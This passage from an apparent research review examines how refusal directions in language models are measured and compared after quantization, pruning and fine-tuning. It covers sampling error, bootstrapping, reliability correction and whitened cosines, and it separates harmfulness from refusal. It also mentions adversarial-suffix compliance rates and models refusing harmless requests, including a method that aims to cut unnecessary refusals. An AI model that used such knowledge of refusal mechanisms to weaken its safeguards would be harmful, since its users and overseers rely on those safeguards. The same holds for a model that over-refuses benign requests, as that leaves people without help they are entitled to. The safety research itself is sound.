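*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compares the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after two kinds of quantization. The cosine similarity was 0.996 for both quantized versions of Llama-2-7B, and 0.99 and 0.994 for those of Llama-3-8B. The paper concludes that quantized models keep the original refusal mechanism.

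Varshney objects that a cosine of 0.996 means little without the number of prompts used to compute it. If the highest measured ρ stays the same at 4,096 dimensions, the split-half cosine is 0.958 for 100 prompts per class and 0.996 for 1,024. If the separation per dimension stays constant instead, the values are 0.984 and 0.998. A score of 0.996 could therefore be well above the cosine between two estimates of the same direction, or slightly below it.

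Chhabra and Khalili found each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Varshney writes that they did not report *n*, but the number is in their description of the experiment, though not in their table of cosines. At that size, the two ways of carrying over ρ give split-half cosines of 0.967 and 0.987, both below 0.996. If the same 128 pairs were run through every version of the model, as the description suggests, the true cosine is at least 0.9959 by the limit derived above, so the direction turned by at most about 5 degrees. This supports the claim that quantization barely moved the direction, although the calculation uses ρ from a much smaller model. Chhabra and Khalili reported attack success rates only for the original and pruned models, so the further claim that safety survived remains unsupported.

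Pruning, which sets less important weights to zero, gave much lower cosines of 0.34 to 0.54 in Llama-2. The main difficulty with these values is a change in token position rather than sampling error. Chhabra and Khalili searched for the best layer and token position again in each compressed model, and in all three pruned versions of Llama-2 the search chose a different token position, so the cosine compared vectors from different places in the prompt. Their results for two pruned versions of Llama-3 also cast doubt on the idea that a higher cosine means a safer model. The version with a cosine of 0.732 complied with 4% of harmful requests when an adversarial string followed them, and the version with 0.902 complied with 13%.

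### Bootstrap checks

Some researchers test the stability of a direction by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from their own prompts, with replacement, and extract the direction from each one. This tends to give a higher cosine than comparing disjoint sets, because each resample reuses prompts from the original sample and so shares its error.

Under the same assumptions, resampling adds a second error about as large as the first, so the expected cosine between a resample and the full sample is √((1 + 2/κ)/(1 + 4/κ)).

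| κ | Two fresh sets | Split halves | Resample and full sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

As κ approaches zero and the estimate becomes pure noise, the cosine between a bootstrap resample's direction and the full-sample estimate levels off at 0.71, while the cosine between two resamples levels off at 0.5.

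Nguyen and colleagues ran 64 bootstrap iterations on their 256 prompt pairs. They call the directions highly stable, with cosines above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the safety-trained Qwen3-8B models, where the cosines were between 0.7 and 0.8. If they compared each resample with the full sample, a cosine of 0.8 would mean that directions from two fresh sets of prompts have a cosine of only 0.44 with each other, and 0.7 would be no better than noise. If they compared resamples with one another, directions from two fresh sets would have a cosine of 0.57 to 0.75. In either case, a low cosine between two training methods in those layers is weak evidence that the methods produced different directions.

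The late-layer cosine of 0.72 between the imitation and preference versions of Gemma-2-9B is stronger evidence of a real difference, since the bootstrap cosines for that model exceeded 0.9. How strong depends on the exact bootstrap value at each layer. A cosine of 0.9 between resample and full sample would correspond to 0.77 between fresh sets of prompts, which isn't far above 0.72. A cosine of 0.99 would correspond to 0.98, which is high enough to rule out the choice of prompts as the explanation.

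Nguyen and colleagues also trained a third version of each model on written reasoning about whether a request is safe. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the imitation and preference directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning direction. Sampling error that lowered all three cosines by a similar factor would not change this ranking, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single value, at least outside the unstable Qwen layers.

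### A fine-tuning score of 0.737

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured a cosine of 0.737 for Mistral-7B after three tasks, using 112 prompts per class. Whether sampling error could explain a value that low depends on ρ in Mistral-7B, but the only available values of ρ are Varshney's from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Using them here assumes that ρ is similar in the two models, which differ in width, family and training.

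With Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, the highest value, 61.3, gives a κ of 103 and a split-half cosine of 0.96. The lowest, 32.9, gives a κ of 30 and a split-half cosine of 0.88. Both sets of figures would be higher if the separation per dimension were held constant. Fine-tuning also shortened the difference of means from 2.89 to 2.08. If the scatter of activations stayed the same, κ in the fine-tuned checkpoint would be about half its original value, and the lowest split-half cosine would drop to 0.79.

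All of these are above 0.737. Even in the least favourable case, the true cosine is between about 0.72 and 0.81 for any error overlap from 0 to 1, which is a rotation of 36 to 44 degrees. If κ is 103 in both checkpoints, a more favourable assumption, the range narrows to 0.73–0.75. So the direction very probably rotated. The calculation would need revising only if ρ in Mistral were much lower than anything Varshney measured. For example, ρ would have to be about 20 for the original model's split-half cosine to fall to 0.737.

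### Correcting for unreliability

A researcher may want to remove the effect of sampling error instead of allowing for it. The standard method, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. For directions, the reliability of an estimate is its expected cosine with an independent estimate of the same size, so

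$$\hat{c} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{R_0 R_t}}$$

where $R_0$ and $R_t$ are the reliabilities in the original model and the fine-tuned checkpoint.

The same relation can show whether noise alone could explain a low score. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) compares which test questions different language models get wrong when irrelevant text appears in the prompt. On one benchmark, every model's pattern of errors had a reliability of at least 0.75, so noise could have reduced the correlations between models by at most a quarter. The observed correlations were near zero, so the models did fail on different questions.

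*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) explains that the correction is valid only if the two errors are independent. Measurements from the same run share that run's noise, which raises the observed correlation even before the correction. Shared prompts raise a cosine in the same way. In the worked example, the true cosine was 0.70 and the shared-prompt score was 0.74. Dividing by the reliability of 0.83 gives 0.89, which is further from the true cosine than the uncorrected score. With a true cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.95, the corrected value would be 1.14, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1.

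Splitting the prompts solves this problem. The researcher extracts the original direction from one half and the fine-tuned direction from the other, so no prompt contributes to both. At κ = 10, the expected cosine across halves is 0.50 and the split-half cosine within each checkpoint is 0.71. Dividing the first by the second recovers 0.70. Averaging over many random splits makes the result steadier.

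Even when errors are independent, the textbook correction can fail if the reliabilities are low. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are to classify, separately for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes it returned a correlation above 1 in magnitude, and the largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were negative or close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero can give a very large result. They proved that the correction's expected squared error is infinite even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. Their alternative corrects only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper end of each one's confidence interval to keep the adjustment modest. Their guarantees cover correlations under normally distributed noise, so a version for cosines would need its own test, but it should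 likewise leave unreliable estimates uncorrected.

No version of the correction fixes a biased choice of prompts. If every harmful prompt comes from AdvBench, both halves share that dataset's peculiarities, and the split-half cosine can't separate them from the true direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, directions for the same contrast, refused harmful requests against answered benign ones, had an average cosine of 0.70 when they came from different data, compared with 0.96 for the small random subsets.

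### "No movement detected" and "preserved"

Varshney detected no movement in the 8-bit model but avoids calling the direction preserved. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that nothing changed and looks for evidence against it, so a null result may mean either that the direction didn't change or that the test was too weak to detect a change. With 89 prompts per class, this test was quite weak. If the errors in the two checkpoints overlapped almost completely, a true rotation of 13 degrees would still have been indistinguishable from noise.

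An ordinary test starts by assuming no change, whereas an equivalence test assumes that the direction has changed by at least a margin chosen in advance, such as a turn of 10 degrees (a cosine of 0.985). The researcher can report that the direction is preserved within the margin only if the data contradict this assumption. The usual form, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), checks for deviations both upward and downward, but a cosine can't exceed 1, so only the lower side matters here. A small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass, while it makes an ordinary test more likely to miss a real change.

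The 8-bit direction would probably pass. Its score of 0.9999 came from shared prompts, and the limit derived earlier puts the true rotation below about 1 degree. However, that figure does not account for random variation in the score, and Varshney set no margin in advance.

Testing a cosine near 1 takes care because standard confidence intervals can be unreliable there. Telezhkina and Wied (2026), in *Cosine metric as a structural economic similarity measure*, simulated estimated cosines between vectors of three economic coefficients. At a true cosine of 0.99, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time in the larger samples. These intervals treat the cosine as linear over the range of the estimation error, which is a poor approximation near 1, where the cosine is almost flat. They suggest testing directly whether the two vectors are proportional. This is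 difficult for refusal directions because the standard test needs the full covariance matrix of the estimates, which a few hundred prompts can't determine in 4,096 dimensions. Simulating the whole comparison with a known rotation is more practical.

Ten degrees is a reasonable margin only if models whose refusal directions rotate by less than that still refuse harmful requests. Researchers can find this out only by testing how the models respond to such requests.

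## How uneven variance across dimensions distorts the score

The cosine adds up products of coordinates at their raw scale. If the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 in one coordinate and by 1 in another, both before and after fine-tuning, the first coordinate contributes a hundred times as much to the sum. Language model activations often vary much more along some directions than others, which researchers call anisotropy. They also use the word for a large mean vector that all activations share, and for extreme values that appear only at particular tokens. These three properties affect a difference of means in different ways.

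### Shared means, rogue dimensions and massive activations

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be near zero, and a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word would mean context had hardly changed its vector. But if random words averaged 0.99, that 0.95 would mean the two uses were less alike than random words typically are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from each score.

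A mean shared by all activations can by itself make their average cosine similarity high. If the mean accounts for 99% of every activation's squared length and the remainders are unrelated, any two activations have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found a non-zero average cosine similarity throughout the residual stream in all four sizes of GPT-2.

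The cosine is a sum of one contribution per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few "rogue dimensions" accounted for most of the total. The problem persists in recent models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared the cosine with rank-based measures across nineteen text encoders and showed, by removing the rogue dimensions, that they caused the gap in performance between the two.

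Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a more extreme case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*: individual numbers in a hidden state that are often several orders of magnitude larger than the median. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a hidden state were massive. *House of Cards* (2024) found that they occur in a few fixed coordinates, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that they typically occur at the first token, at punctuation or at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". They are also hard to eliminate by changing a model's architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the massive values reappeared inside that channel.

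### What cancels in a difference of means

Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average removes any mean vector that all activations share. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state more generally that adding a constant vector to all activations leaves the difference between any two of them unchanged but can change the cosine between them. The usual complaint about cosines between raw embeddings therefore doesn't carry over unchanged to refusal directions. It does apply to comparisons of raw activations, such as the cosines above 0.96 that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reported between activations from before and after training. A large shared mean could account for much of that similarity.

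Massive activations often cancel for the same reason. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some of them have a fixed size in particular coordinates regardless of the input. Refusal directions are usually computed at formatting tokens that are identical in every prompt, so a massive value there should appear in both averages.

The cancellation fails if a massive value appears for only some prompts. If a coordinate jumps to 1,000 in 6 of 128 harmful prompts and 3 of 128 harmless ones, the difference of means in that coordinate is about 23, even when the jump is unrelated to harm. If the jump occurs in a few more or fewer prompts after fine-tuning, the score could change noticeably. A researcher can check for this by finding the largest coordinates of the difference of means and looking at their values on each prompt.

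High-variance coordinates don't cancel if the two classes differ on them, and here the cosine can mislead in either direction.

### How one coordinate can raise or lower the score

In the invented examples below, each list gives the difference of means coordinate by coordinate.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned checkpoint | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10, −1, −1, −1 | 0.94 |
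| Deflation | nine 1s and a 3 | nine 1s and a −3 | 0 |

In the first row, the large coordinate stays fixed while the other three reverse. The inner product is 100 − 3 = 97 and each squared length is 103, so the cosine is 0.94. The large coordinate contributes 0.97 of this and the other three together contribute −0.03. In the second row, nine of the ten coordinates stay fixed, but the square of the one that reverses equals the sum of the other nine squares. The nine fixed coordinates together contribute 0.5 and the reversed one contributes −0.5, so the cosine is zero.

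*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves a limiting case of this distortion for image models. The cosine of two vectors approaches 1 when both have a large enough value in the same coordinate, regardless of their other values, and approaches 0 when the large values are in different coordinates.

The score of 0.94 is fair if refusal depends on the large coordinate, but may be misleading if it doesn't. A coordinate's size in the residual stream is a poor guide to its importance, because each layer normalises the stream and rescales its coordinates with learned weights before using it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found that the low-variance bulk of the stream was still necessary for generating text. Small coordinates can therefore matter to behaviour while hardly affecting the cosine.

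### The random baseline under uneven variance

When variance is even across all *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. The general case uses two independent random vectors **x** and **y** with mean zero and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary along every direction.

1. The inner product of **x** and **y** averages zero.
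2. For a fixed **x**, the variance of the inner product is **x**ᵀΣ**x**. Averaged over **x**, this is tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes of the distribution.
3. The expected squared length of each vector is tr(Σ), the sum of those variances.
4. Dividing the typical size of the inner product by the typical product of the lengths gives

$$\text{standard deviation of } \cos\theta \approx \frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

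The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$, which many papers call the participation ratio, equals *d* when every direction has the same variance and 1 when all the variance lies along one direction. At an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, about nine times what it would be if 4,096 dimensions had equal variance.

An effective dimension of 50 is realistic. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small transformers with 768 dimensions and found effective dimensions of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last. These imply standard deviations in cosine similarity of about 0.32 in the middle layers and 0.12 or less at the last, compared with 0.036 under even variance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. In eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda removed the direction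 of the predicted token and the directions along which prompts differed most. The remainder spans thousands of dimensions but still had an effective dimension of only 28 to 64.

When variance is uneven, some moderate cosines could plausibly be due to chance. The cosines between Zhong and Li's refusal and compliant-persona directions are 12 and 17 standard deviations from zero under even variance, but would be only 1.3 and 2.0 from zero if the effective dimension were 50 in both models. Zhong and Li's comparison with a random direction can't rule out chance, because the cosine between a uniformly random direction and any fixed vector has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, however uneven the model's variance is. By contrast, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's fine-tuning score of 0.737 would still be more than five standard deviations above zero at an effective dimension of 50.

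The estimated effective dimension depends on which activations go into it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) subtracts the mean first because it would otherwise dominate the result. If the mean accounted for 90% of the squared length, the effective dimension could not exceed 1.3, no matter how evenly the activations varied around the mean.

Mixing harmful and harmless prompts causes a similar problem. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* found that the two classes were 61 standard deviations apart at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In an equal mixture, that separation alone would account for 38% of the total variance and keep the effective dimension below 7. The variance within each class gives a more useful estimate for the baseline. This estimate also needs many prompts, because *N* activations can't give an effective dimension above *N* − 1.

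A researcher can measure the baseline directly instead of using the formula. They randomly divide harmless prompts into two groups and take the difference between the groups' mean activations in the original model, then do the same with other harmless prompts in the fine-tuned checkpoint. The baseline is the spread of the cosine between these two differences over many repetitions. The split-half cosine needs no adjustment for uneven variance because, to a first approximation, it depends only on the total variance.

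### Standardized and whitened cosines

To stop a few coordinates from dominating the score, a researcher can change the inner product. With a matrix *M* of weights, the cosine becomes

$$\cos_M(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^\top M \mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{u}^\top M \mathbf{u}}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top M \mathbf{v}}}$$

| Cosine | *M* | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Identity matrix | One unit matters equally in every coordinate |
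| Standardized | Inverse variance of each coordinate | One standard deviation matters equally in every coordinate |
| Whitened | Inverse of the full covariance matrix | One standard deviation matters equally in every direction, including mixtures of coordinates |
| Output-based | Covariance of the output vectors of the vocabulary | A direction matters to the extent that it changes the scores of possible next tokens |

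Standardizing changes the cosine in both invented examples. If the large coordinate in the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the others 1, the differences become (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1), and the cosine falls from 0.94 to −0.5. If the large coordinate in the second has a standard deviation of 3, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. The new scores reflect the share of coordinates that changed, which is the right measure only if the coordinates are equally important.

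The difference of means from each checkpoint should be divided by the same standard deviations, for example those of the original model. Suppose the difference is (1, 1) in both checkpoints and both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 in the original model, but fine-tuning reduces the first to 0.1. Dividing by each checkpoint's own standard deviations would give (1, 1) and (10, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.77 even though the original differences are identical.

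Converting a direction back to the original coordinates is another source of error. *EmoRSS* (2026), which aims to reduce unnecessary refusals, finds its refusal direction by training a linear classifier, or probe, on standardized activations. To recover the direction, it must divide each of the probe's weights by that coordinate's standard deviation. Using the weights unchanged would rotate the direction. A difference of means must instead be multiplied by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues explain that a change of scale affects the two in opposite ways because a difference of means is a displacement in activation space, whereas a probe is a function that scores activations. They are easy to confuse because software stores both as lists of *d* numbers.

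### How whitening amplifies noise

Whitening goes further than standardizing because it also removes correlations between coordinates. To do this, it stretches the directions along which activations barely vary. In an experiment on images of digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) found variances from about 0.015 to 36.6, so equalizing them means stretching the narrowest direction 49 times as much as the widest.

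Stretching the narrow directions also stretches any sampling error in them. In an invented model with 4,096 dimensions, 50 have a variance of 1 and the rest 0.001. A researcher estimates the refusal direction from 128 prompts per class. The table shows the expected cosine between two such estimates from separate prompts, calculated by the reasoning behind the split-half formula.

| True difference of means | Plain cosine | Whitened cosine |
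|---|---|---|
| Length 10, in the high-variance dimensions | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Length 1, in the low-variance dimensions | 0.54 | 0.94 |

In the first case, the squared length of the true difference before whitening is 100 and that of the error is about 0.84. Whitening leaves the difference at 100 but raises the error to 64, because all 4,096 dimensions contribute equally. In the second case, whitening also stretches the true difference, and the estimate becomes more reliable. Whitening can therefore reduce or increase noise, depending on where the refusal direction lies. A whitened score needs its own split-half cosine, computed with the same *M*.

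This example assumes that the researcher knows the covariance matrix exactly, which isn't possible with a few hundred prompts. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a whitened cosine to compare two directions at each layer, with a covariance matrix estimated from 600 prompts. That matrix has at most 599 non-zero variances. To make it invertible, the paper adds 0.001 to every variance, so a direction with zero variance across the prompts gets a weight of 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction with a variance of 1. The whitened cosines run from 0.471 at the first layer to −0.231 at layer 30, and without split-half values it is hard to tell how much of this pattern is noise.

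A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with an even one. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses the form

$$\Sigma^{(\lambda)} = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{q}\,I$$

where *q* is the number of dimensions. At λ = 0 this gives full whitening, and at λ = 1 it gives the plain cosine. Reporting the score at several values of λ would show whether a conclusion depends on directions with very little estimated variance.

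### Inner products based on the model's output

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, question whether the plain cosine is meaningful. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation with that token's "unembedding" vector. Multiplying all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix, and the final activations by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every score and the model's behaviour unchanged, but it can change the cosines between the model's vectors. Training depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it does not favour one set of coordinates over another.

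Their alternative, the causal inner product, is designed to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They assume that knowing one such property of a randomly chosen vocabulary word gives little information about the other. Together, these conditions lead to a family of inner products. They choose the one defined by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, but acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it.

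That formula applies to differences between unembedding vectors. For differences between activations, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses the covariance rather than its inverse. Adding a vector to the final activation raises some token scores and lowers others. With the covariance, the output-based cosine of two vectors is the correlation between these changes across the vocabulary.

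Park and colleagues tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B and found that most pairs were nearly perpendicular, as intended. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that such perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. If so, the result is weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning.

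The larger difficulty for refusal directions is that they can come from intermediate layers, which Park and colleagues do not address. Arditi and colleagues' direction for Llama-3 8B comes from layer 12 of 32, and later layers can transform it considerably before it affects any token. In Oskin's 12-layer models, attention's contribution to the residual stream was 75 to 96 degrees away from the final token scores at every layer. An inner product built from the unembedding vectors could therefore give little weight to much of what the middle layers compute.

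The objection about arbitrary coordinates is also weaker for fine-tuning than for comparisons between unrelated models. Oskin found that two models trained from different random starting points represented concepts in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a raw cosine between their directions would mean little. A fine-tuned checkpoint starts from the original model's weights and inherits its coordinates. The raw cosine between the two checkpoints' refusal directions is therefore well defined, although it still depends on the scale of each coordinate.

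### Evidence that the choice of scale matters

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares the plain cosine with one weighted by the covariance of the test activations. Both were used to predict how well a probe trained to detect true statements of one kind would work on another kind. The plain cosine explained 56% of the variation in performance, and the weighted one explained 98%. In other conditions, the plain cosine explained as little as 1%, while the weighted one explained at least 95%.

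This success follows partly from the definition, because the covariance-weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data, and probes whose scores agree should perform similarly. The result still shows that the plain cosine can miss functional similarity almost entirely. It doesn't show that refusal directions need the same weighting, because a refusal direction is a displacement, and the corresponding matrix for displacements is the inverse covariance.

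In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared the refusal directions of two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with that of Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens through a recurrent state instead of attention. Since these models do not share coordinates, the researchers ran the same prompts through each transformer and Falcon-Mamba and found the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. They then rotated the transformer's refusal direction and computed its cosine with Falcon-Mamba's.

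| Source of the direction | Rotation fitted to raw activations | Rotation fitted to standardized activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.998 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.998 |

The fitting procedure minimizes the total squared error, so on raw activations it aligns the high-variance dimensions well and the refusal direction less well. Standardizing the activations gives every dimension a similar influence on the fit.

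This experiment compares different architectures rather than a model before and after fine-tuning, and the rotation changed between the two columns, so they don't score the same pair of vectors. A fine-tuning study normally has no rotation to fit, so standardizing might change the score much less, and could lower it. Bosco and Srinivasan also warn against relying on geometric similarity alone. With a more flexible map than a rotation, even a random source direction reached a cosine of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

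Researchers could test the effect of scale using activations they already have. They would compute the plain and standardized cosines for the same two checkpoints and list the coordinates that contribute most to each. If the two cosines are similar and no small group of coordinates dominates, the choice of scale probably matters little. If they differ widely, the score depends on which coordinates are assumed to be important, and only an experiment on the model's behaviour can test that assumption.

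## What the extracted direction represents: harmfulness, topic or refusal

Harmful and harmless prompts differ in at least four ways, and the standard difference of means combines all four into one vector, which researchers call the refusal direction. A harmful request could hurt someone if the model fulfilled it. It tends to concern different subjects, such as weapons or fraud instead of recipes or grammar. Its wording may also differ, for example in length or in whether it is a question. Finally, a safety-trained model prepares to refuse it. Using more prompts and a better choice of scale makes the vector more precise but doesn't separate these four differences.

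### Four cells and six contrasts

To separate harmfulness from refusal, a researcher needs prompts that are harmful but answered, or harmless but refused. Prompts can be sorted into four groups by whether they are harmful and whether the model refuses them: harmful-refused (HR), harmful-complied (HC), benign-refused (BR) and benign-complied (BC). A typical BR prompt is a harmless question with alarming words, such as how to annihilate bed bugs. The original model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones, so the usual refusal direction is roughly HR − BC, and these two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal.

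The table shows what each contrast would isolate if, as a first approximation, harm added a vector **H** to the activation and the intention to refuse added a vector **R**. The last column gives the average cosine between repeated estimates of each contrast at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

| Contrast | What remains | Cosine between repeated estimates |
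|---|---|---|
| HR − BC | **H** + **R** | 0.92 |
| HR − BR | **H**, among refused prompts | 0.94 |
| HC − BC | **H**, among answered prompts | 0.88 |
| HR − HC | **R**, among harmful prompts | 0.86 |
| BR − BC | **R**, among benign prompts | 0.77 |
| HC − BR | **H** − **R** | 0.92 |

None of these contrasts removes subject matter or wording. For that, the researcher has to write prompts that match in both.

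### Precise estimates of different things

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed HR − BC directions from small random subsets of prompts, and these had an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference direction. BR − BC directions from subsets of the same size had an average cosine of only 0.10 with that reference, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. Either kind of direction could be called "the refusal direction", because both contrast prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers.

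Sampling error explains little of this gap, since correcting for the lower reliability of BR − BC raises the cosine only from 0.10 to about 0.11. The two contrasts also share the BC cell, which should make them more alike. Their cosine would be 0.5 if the averages of HR, BR and BC were equally far apart.

If **H** and **R** are perpendicular, a cosine of 0.10 means that **R** makes up a tenth of the length of HR − BC and 1% of its squared length. The standard refusal direction would then be almost entirely a harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests whether or not the model refuses them.

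But the measurements don't fit this simple model. HR − HC and BR − BC should both equal **R**, giving a cosine of 1, but the measured cosine was 0.28. The cosine between HR − HC and HR − BC should be 0.10, but it was 0.47. Perhaps refusing a question about bed bugs involves a different internal process from refusing one about bombs. The cells may also differ in other ways, since the harmful requests a language model answers aren't a random sample. If they are milder or better disguised than the ones it refuses, HR − HC still partly reflects harmfulness.

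A low sampling error therefore shows only that another sample from the same source would give a similar vector. For example, a BR − BC direction that used 23 benign refusals from XSTest, a test set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them, had an average cosine of 0.15 with BR − BC directions from the larger pool. It was more similar to that pool's HR − BC directions, with a cosine of 0.53, despite their different label.

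### Topic and kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* extracted a direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions for safety categories tended to resemble one another, as did those for requests the model lacked the ability or information to answer. Directions extracted from repeated samples of the same category had cosine similarities of at least 0.96, so noise can't account for the differences between categories.

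The directions could reflect the topic of the prompts, so the researchers labelled the subject of every prompt and found that each category covered many subjects. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite another kind of refusal, extracted a new direction, and added it to the activations while the model processed 50 harmful prompts. The direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26. Directions from three rewrites towards safety moved between 4 and 7 answers, and those from two other rewrites had no measurable effect. The paper concludes that the directions mainly reflect the reason for refusing.

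That conclusion is about differences between categories. Ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of benign prompts, so any general difference in topic or wording between that pool and the refused prompts would be part of all ten directions and raise the cosine similarities between them.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled topic and wording more tightly. They built 213 sets of four prompts from shared templates, such as a request for someone's phone number. In each set, one prompt called for a refusal because the model couldn't know the answer, and another because answering would be unsafe. The other two were controls, each with a small edit that made the request answerable. In six models, the knowledge-refusal and safety-refusal directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most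 similar.

Since the knowledge prompts were not harmful, this overlap is better evidence of a shared refusal component than any comparison of unmatched prompts. It may still overstate how much the two kinds of refusal share, because it comes from the best layer and because both directions also reflect the edit that made a prompt answerable. The two kinds of refusal were also not interchangeable. Classifiers that Son and colleagues trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

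Adding a direction to the activations is a poor way to find out whether it represents harmfulness, topic or refusal. At full strength, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of test prompts, harmful and benign alike. Directional ablation was more selective. Removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed test set, while removing directions extracted from a filtered mixture of all the categories stopped 79% on average. A researcher who tracks a direction from one narrow set of prompts may therefore be tracking something that has little control over refusal in general.

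### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The same prompts can also give different directions at different tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. They chose these positions because removing the formatting tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, even though the requests were unchanged.

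At each token position they tested, Zhao and colleagues found the centres of the activations for refused harmful requests (HR) and answered benign requests (BC). They then checked which centre was closer to the activations for the two exceptions, answered harmful requests and refused benign requests. At the last instruction token, activations grouped by harm, so answered harmful requests were closer to the HR centre. At the last prompt token, activations grouped by behaviour, and the same requests were closer to the BC centre. The last instruction token was the only tested position where both exceptions grouped by harm in every model.

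They acknowledge that the model might have misclassified those requests, in which case the activations at the later token would still represent whether the model classifies a request as harmful. To test this, they appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction from the last prompt token generally left it at "No". On a harmful request, where the correct answer is "Certainly", adding the refusal direction pushed the model towards "No".

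If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, it should have produced "Certainly". The direction seems instead to promote words of refusal, whatever they mean in context. If so, the unchanged "No" on harmless requests is weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same, since the direction could have produced that word directly. Outside this task, adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a direction that triggers refusal may do so by making the request seem harmful.

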